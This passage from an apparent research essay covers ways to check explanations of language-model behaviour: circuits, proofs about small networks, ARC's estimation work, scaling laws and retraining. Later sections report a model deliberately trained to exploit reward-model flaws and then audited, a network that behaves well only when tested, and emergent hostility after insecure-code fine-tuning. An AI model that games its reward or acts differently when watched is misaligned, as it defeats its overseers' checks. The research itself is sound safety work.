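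Circuits that look different can also share one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and should continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using words of different frequency. The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between rare and common words also worked.

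They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. The tests correctly distinguished the two rules. This makes the main result much more convincing, although a single component could still contain separate mechanisms, because the tests did not examine differences within components.

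*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst makes and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. This result and that of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* can both be right because the two studies varied different things, but the latter does not show that rival circuits are always equivalent. An analyst who gets two different circuits therefore has to test whether they do the same job. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes guarantees that a circuit will stay stable when the examples used to find it change. That would remove one source of variation, but it would not guarantee that the circuit is correct.

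Results also depend on the level of detail at which a circuit is described. Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task. With whole heads and blocks as the units, and using EAP-IG, 89% of a typical circuit's parts recurred in at least half of the examples. With neurons as the units, the figure was 4%. But the circuits of heads and blocks were hardly specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific.

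This makes circuits hard to use as reference explanations. A circuit of general-purpose blocks can't show which features of a question should matter for a particular task, and a circuit that changes from question to question can't support a general claim about the task. The circuit also depends on the method used to find it. EAP-IG and another method, RelP, produced circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), which is lower than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

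### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers too often treat a good score as proof of a mechanism. Researchers who conclude from patching that a circuit produces a behaviour are assuming that the circuit includes every relevant route, that the patch did not activate a normally dormant route, and that the score measures the behaviour of interest. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that a patch can change the output through a dormant route, so the second assumption can fail in practice.

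Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed them in part. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without distinguishing the two, three did so with caveats, and two kept them separate. One person coded the papers, which were not a random sample, so the counts don't show how common the problem is.

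A follow-up on 30 papers adds little to the main finding. It also reports that none had a dedicated section, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as titles, which can't show what sections a paper contains. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper had disclosed the assumptions.

Lin and Liu anticipate three objections: that interpretability is engineering and not causal science, that formal disclosure is premature, and that authors would fill the new section with boilerplate. They answer the first by exempting papers that make no causal claims. A researcher who uses a circuit to check an assessor can't claim that exemption, because the check is meant to find out whether a feature causes failures.

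The check does not always require a unique circuit, though. Suppose the circuits that fit GPT-2's behaviour on IOI differ in which heads detect the repeated name, but all depend on detecting it. They would all predict more errors when the repetition is harder to detect, and an experiment could test that without settling which heads detect it. If the circuits make different predictions about the effect of distance between the two mentions of the name, testing sentences with longer gaps can rule some of them out, which the original prompts may not do.

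## What could take the place of governing laws for a neural network

Circuits give an analyst something to compare an attribution with, but they are hypotheses that need testing themselves. The Lorenz-63 references needed no such testing, because the equations had generated all the data. A sceptic could conclude that mechanistic checks work for emulators of physical equations but can't work for language models:

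1. A mechanistic check needs a reference explanation that does not depend on the learned predictor.
2. Only governing laws supply such a reference.
3. Neural networks have no governing laws.
4. So no comparable check exists for predictors of their behaviour.

The demand for independence is reasonable, since a reference fitted to the same records as the predictor would share its errors, but the other two premises are weaker. A reference does not have to be complete to expose a mistake. Brêda and colleagues' land cover swap showed that part of an importance score came from correlation, without needing a correct value for any other input.

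### A network's arithmetic is known exactly

If a law is an exact rule for what a system does next, neural networks have one. Anyone with the weights can calculate the network's output for any input. A language model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The calculation doesn't rely on approximations of nature that might be wrong, and a researcher can repeat it with one thing changed.

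Rerunning the network is often a better way than using equations to find out whether a feature of the task affects the target's behaviour. For example, comparing the network's behaviour on ten additions in one prompt with its behaviour on ten additions spread across ten prompts requires no theory of the network.

The arithmetic inside a neural network doesn't provide a compact account of the network's behaviour. Similarly, the fact that a balloon expands when heated isn't obvious from the laws of motion for each of its molecules, but it follows in one line from the gas law. Barez and colleagues say that developers specify how neural networks learn, but not what they learn. A developer could trace every multiplication behind a wrong answer and still not know whether the model failed because the question was long.

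Rerunning also covers only the cases that somebody runs. If a failure occurs once in a million requests, it takes about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Outsiders usually can't get the weights of commercial models, so they can vary the prompt but not the activations. The sceptic can therefore still argue, more narrowly, that without a compact account there is no reference for rare cases or for the steps inside the network.

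### Biology tests mechanisms without universal laws

The bacterium *E. coli* makes an enzyme for digesting lactose mainly when lactose is present. A predictor trained on records of sugars and enzyme levels might give high importance to whether the bacterium has a useful sugar to digest. François Jacob and Jacques Monod worked out the mechanism around 1960. A repressor protein sits on the DNA and blocks the enzyme's gene, and a substance the cell makes from lactose pulls the repressor off.

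Biologists can test this account by changing parts of the mechanism. Bacteria with a broken repressor gene make the enzyme all the time, and adding a working copy of the gene restores control. Another test uses IPTG, an artificial molecule that removes the repressor but can't be digested by the bacterium. The bacterium still makes the enzyme, so the sugar's usefulness is only correlated with what triggers production. None of this requires a universal law. Other bacteria control their enzymes differently, and even *E. coli* makes little of this one when it has plenty of glucose.

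The philosopher James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that such relations can still be explanatory. On his account, a relation is explanatory if it is invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under some range of interventions on its variables. For example, the force of a spring is F = kx, where x is the distance it is stretched and k is a constant that differs between springs. The formula fails if the stretch is too great, but within its range it correctly describes how the force would change if the stretch changed, which makes it explanatory on Woodward's account.

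A relation between the number of sums in a prompt and a model's error rate could take the place of a governing law if it held when researchers set the number themselves. One objection is that invariance is too easy to achieve, because almost any relation will survive some interventions. This one might hold for one version of a model and disappear in the next. Woodward can reply that invariance comes in degrees, but then anyone who uses such a relation as a reference has to establish the range over which it holds. Clean interventions are also harder to make on prompts than on springs, because it is difficult to lengthen a question without changing anything else about it.

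For neural networks, researchers can use four main kinds of reference in place of governing laws: solutions of small networks, estimates derived from weights, regularities of training, and causes that they plant themselves.

### Modular addition, worked through

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, then worked out the algorithm it had learned. The algorithm works like a clock, which adds hours and keeps the remainder after division by 12.

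On a clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The network turns each number into an angle, at 30° per hour, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. For 9, the angle α is 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. For 5, the angle β is 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The network then combines these numbers as in two school identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The results are 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°, or two o'clock. For each possible answer c, with angle γ, the network computes a score:

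cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ

The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, so a little noise could cause a mistake. The network widens the gap by adding up the scores from several clocks that run at different speeds. The table shows this for two clocks, one that moves 30° per hour and one that moves 150°.

| Hours from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
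|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 30° per hour | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score at 150° per hour | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The gap between the right answer and the best wrong one has grown from 0.13 to 1. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies. They supported their account by examining the weights and activations and ablating individual frequencies.

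This solution could rule out a plausible explanation of the network's confidence. Suppose a predictor of that confidence relies on whether the sum passes twelve o'clock. This would seem natural to people, who do such sums by adding and then subtracting 12. But the algorithm has no subtraction step, and 9 + 5 gets exactly the same scores as 1 + 1. If confidence did depend on passing twelve in some set of records, the cause would have to be something else, such as a flaw in how the network carries out the algorithm.

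The solution applies only to networks that use this algorithm, however. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that some networks average the two points on the clock face instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 9 and 3 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction, so the network can't use that clock for this pair. A predictor that attributed low confidence to the distance between the two numbers would be right about such a network and wrong about one that adds angles. Knowing the task, and that both networks always answer correctly, isn't enough to tell which algorithm each one uses.

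These solutions come from the weights and from trigonometry, so they don't depend on any predictor. But the networks are tiny (Nanda and colleagues' had roughly 200,000 weights), and the task has only 113² = 12,769 possible questions. A fully trained network also makes almost no mistakes, so a predictor of failures has very little to learn from.

### Proofs of accuracy

A persuasive account of an algorithm can still leave out part of what the network does. One way to check is to turn the account into a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program called a verifier takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A better explanation should let the verifier guarantee a higher accuracy with less computation.

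In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues used explanations of how small transformers find the largest of several numbers to shorten proofs about their performance. For four numbers between 0 and 63, checking every case takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. Suppose the explanation is that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A verifier using a simplified version of the proof would check that each number attracts more attention than every smaller one, which takes 2,016 comparisons, and that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. The verifier would then have to allow for the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out.

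Those allowances caused most of the trouble. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and eight unexplained effects can each raise or lower that lead by 1. A proof has to assume that all eight lower it, which makes the lead −3, so it can't guarantee a right answer. If the effects were random, the lead would be negative in only 9 of the 256 possible combinations. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for guarantees about typical cases.

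A proof covers every input of a given kind, so it can refute an attribution without relying on test cases that may be unrepresentative. If a predictor attributed a 10% failure rate to repeated numbers, a proof of 99% accuracy on all lists with repeats would refute it. A guarantee of only 60% wouldn't confirm the attribution, because it might mean either that the network fails often or that the explanation is poor. The method has also been hard to extend. The transformers in the study had one layer and no MLP blocks, and the proofs yielded no qualitatively new insights about them.

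### How small a network has to be

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, sets a stricter standard for explanations than identifying a recognisable algorithm. In *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, an explanation must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy. The best-studied networks in the collection take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

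| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

The smallest network's task is to identify the smaller of two numbers. Its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ change between regions of the input space, and near the line x₀ = x₁ they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only in a thin wedge along that line. The width of the wedge gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which closely matches the measured rate.

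Whether the network confuses two numbers depends on the gap between them relative to their size. It can confuse 1.0000 with 1.0001, which differ by one part in 10,000, but it always gets 0.0010 and 0.0011 right, because they differ by 10%. The absolute gap is 0.0001 in both pairs. A predictor of the network's errors that used the absolute gap would probably still do well, so it would be easy to wrongly attribute the errors to that gap.

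ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by counting bits of surprise, where one bit is a yes-or-no check that was equally likely to go either way. The explanation of the ten-weight network requires 14 bits of checks on the weights, 4 on the larger coefficient in various regions, and 22 on the near-equality of the coefficients. ARC finds it plausible that training had to apply this total of 40 bits of selection, so the explanation doesn't seem to be missing anything important. The region-by-region approach fails for deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially.

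In the 432-weight network, ARC's researchers found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one item left out. They also built a larger network by hand on this principle, and it was 99% accurate. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to the handmade ones, or estimate the trained network's accuracy well.

Even a partial explanation of a network can rule out some supposed causes of its errors. None of these networks adds a constant at any step, so multiplying all the inputs by ten multiplies all the output scores by ten and leaves the answer unchanged. If some set of records made large numbers look like a cause of errors, we could reject that explanation from the network's design alone, even for the 432-weight network that nobody fully understands.

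### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Solving networks by hand won't scale to language models, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants algorithms that can estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running samples through it. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanations these algorithms use may be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice about a network's structure, some such algorithm can always match the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computing. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

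ARC has no formal definition of a "mechanistic" estimate, but its working rule is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and the structural analysis so far suggests an average output of 0. A researcher tries 100 inputs, and the network outputs 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average would be 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until someone found a structural reason for the network to output 1 on the other inputs too. The rule looks unreasonable for an ordinary network, but it would be valuable for one that had learned to behave well only when tested.

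The main method is cumulant propagation. Suppose a neuron receives z = 3x₁ + 4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. Then z is normal with a standard deviation of 5. The neuron replaces negative values with 0, so its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2, which can be calculated without running the network. The next layer is harder because its inputs are no longer exactly normal. The algorithm therefore passes on a list of cumulants, which are statistics that include averages, covariances, and measures of how far a distribution departs from normal.

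Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested this on networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of computation, and with four it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They also proved that, for a fixed depth, the method beats sampling if the layers are wide enough and the required error is small, but the proof covers polynomial activation functions and most of the experiments used another kind.

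Such estimates could matter most for rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues compared their method with 5,695 random samples, which took about the same amount of computation. That many samples give a worse estimate than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The new method's relative error was still under 30% for events 100 times rarer.

Structure can help even more, if it is real. *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying the probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸, which no feasible amount of sampling could measure. But if all three conditions had a common cause, the true probability could be as high as 10⁻⁶, a trillion times greater, so the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ depends on good evidence that the conditions are independent.

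Depth remains a serious obstacle. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to improve on the method and predicted that the best algorithms would avoid sampling entirely. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes an improved form of cumulant propagation whose error was still about eight times that of sampling with carefully chosen inputs. This is only a participant's account of published entries, and it was written with a language model's help. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and has a deadline of 17 October 2026. These networks should suit cumulant propagation better, because Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error depends on the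 ratio of depth to width, which falls from 1/8 to 1/64.

Training is a bigger obstacle. A random network has no learned behaviour for an assessor to attribute correctly or incorrectly. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offers some evidence from language models. It describes earlier work in which methods that use a model's internals beat naive sampling at estimating rare outputs. ARC reports only partial progress on mechanistic estimates with guarantees for networks with a single trained layer. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher speaking for himself writes that his colleagues don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of identifying and using learned structure. He also warns that structure might be so well hidden in the weights that no efficient analysis could recover it, so he hopes to record the structure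 as training creates it.

If the programme succeeded, it could check an assessor by estimating the target's failure rate on short questions and on otherwise similar long ones. If the two rates were the same, the assessor would be wrong to attribute failures to length. For common failures, rerunning the target to compare the rates already takes less compute. The estimates would be most useful for failures too rare to appear in existing records. They would not use the target's past behaviour, so confounders in those records would not affect them. The estimates would still depend on the advice about structure, which the estimator may have to accept without checking.

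### Scaling laws and theories of training

Scaling laws look most like the laws of physics, and they apply to the largest models. A scaling law relates a model's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, to its size and training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) fitted this one to more than 400 language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

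L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The researchers chose N and D and trained a model for each combination, so the formula describes the effects of interventions. It is therefore invariant in Woodward's sense, at least within the range they tested and for similar training methods.

The formula can correct mistaken explanations of why one model outperforms another. Suppose a predictor that covers many target systems attributes one family's success to its architecture. A model from that family and a less successful model each have 70 billion weights, but the first trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and the second on 140 billion. The formula predicts a difference in loss of 0.15 from the data alone. If the measured difference is also 0.15, the architecture explains little of it.

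Even here, the precision is limited. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data and got different constants, which predict a difference of 0.10 in this example. Whether an architectural effect of 0.05 shows up could therefore depend on which constants are used.

Scaling laws are almost no help with single cases. They predict a model's loss, which is an average over a huge amount of text, so two models with the same loss could fail on entirely different questions. A lower loss doesn't even guarantee better behaviour on a particular task. In *Inverse Scaling*, Ian McKenzie and colleagues (2023) collected 11 tasks on which larger models did worse. If an assessor attributes a failure to the wording of one question, a scaling law can't be used to check that explanation, because it doesn't take wording into account.

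Mathematical theories of deep learning go further than fitted curves because they derive a network's statistics from its architecture. But Wu and colleagues point out that the theory of wide networks, as in Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin's *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), mostly fixes an input and averages over random weights, which physicists call an annealed average. More recent work by Hanin (2024) and by Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) has the same focus. Cumulant propagation instead fixes the weights of one network and averages over inputs, which is a quenched average.

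A theory can be right about the average over many networks and wrong about each one, which matters a great deal for checking a predictor. If half of 1,000 networks always answer "yes" and the other half always answer "no", the average is correctly 50% "yes", but that figure is wrong for every network. Such a theory could still expose a bad attribution if it showed that all networks trained in a certain way share some property. The theory would then be independent of both the predictor and the target's records.

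### Causes planted by training

Researchers can also create a reference by deciding in advance what will cause a behaviour, as InterpBench does for small networks. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) did the same with a large language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

Researchers first trained a language model on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The documents claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. Further training rewarded the language model for exploiting some of these flaws. It then began to exploit others that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models instead of separate habits.

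Researchers planted a hidden objective in a model, and four teams then investigated it without knowing what the researchers had done. Three teams found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. The researchers could grade the teams' answers because they had planted the objective themselves.

Researchers could also use the same model to test a predictor. Suppose the predictor uses whether a recipe is for a dessert to forecast whether the model will add unwanted chocolate. It might forecast well if most of the recorded recipes were desserts. To check whether the planted belief is responsible for the behaviour, a researcher could train a copy of the model on documents claiming that reward models dislike chocolate. If the chocolate disappeared from both desserts and savoury dishes, the type of recipe would at most influence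 when the belief affects the model's behaviour.

Knowing the planted cause of a behaviour isn't enough to establish its mechanism. The developers know which documents they used, but the network may have learned something else that produces the same answers. Marks and colleagues' test with unrewarded flaws addresses this problem by examining behaviour, but it doesn't identify the components that carry the belief.

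Planted causes may also be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Julian Minder and colleagues (2025) compared language models before and after training on a narrow subject. They subtracted the original model's activations from the new model's on the first few tokens of unrelated text. The difference often revealed the subject, and adding it to the model's activations made the model write text like its new training data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened these traces.

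A behaviour that emerges from trillions of varied tokens probably has a less concentrated cause than a planted one. Finding a planted cause is therefore an easy test, and success is only moderate evidence that a method would find a natural cause. Failure is more informative, since a method that can't find a cause under favourable conditions probably shouldn't be trusted under worse ones.

### Retraining with one factor changed

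Controlled retraining avoids some of this artificiality by starting from a behaviour that nobody planted on purpose. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a selected set.

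The model's hostility depended on the context in which the assistant wrote the insecure code, not on the code alone. The researchers trained another copy on the same code, but in this dataset the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class about security. This copy didn't become hostile. An attribution method that looked only at the assistant's code would therefore have missed the cause.

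Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, fitted a linear predictor of how strongly Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct tends to refuse a request, using 75 features from a sparse autoencoder. To attribute the predictor's weights to training data, they updated the model slightly on each of 200 training examples separately and calculated how the weights would change. Some examples had their largest effect on features they were not meant to influence. Retraining without such examples raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on the full set.

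The retraining is better evidence than the predictor's weights. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, the predictor classified 69.6% correctly, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. One of its features responded to conspiracy theories in harmful requests and to business emails in harmless ones, but the predictor had to give both the same weight. Habibi and colleagues therefore treat the predictor as a rough guide to the model's decisions. If the model improves when retrained without the chosen examples, this shows that those examples were harming it. The improvement supports the attribution itself only if it is larger than the improvement from removing the same number of examples at random or by a simpler rule.

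Chance is also a problem because training with a different random seed produces a different model. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a gain of 4.5 points could easily be luck. If we instead compare the averages of five runs each, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1.3 points, and the same gain would be convincing.

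Developers can afford to repeat the last stage of a small model's training five times, but repeating the whole training of a leading model even once would cost far more than most checks could justify. They can run the comparison on smaller models instead, but then they have to assume that the cause works the same way at full size, and they can't test that assumption using scaling laws for average loss.
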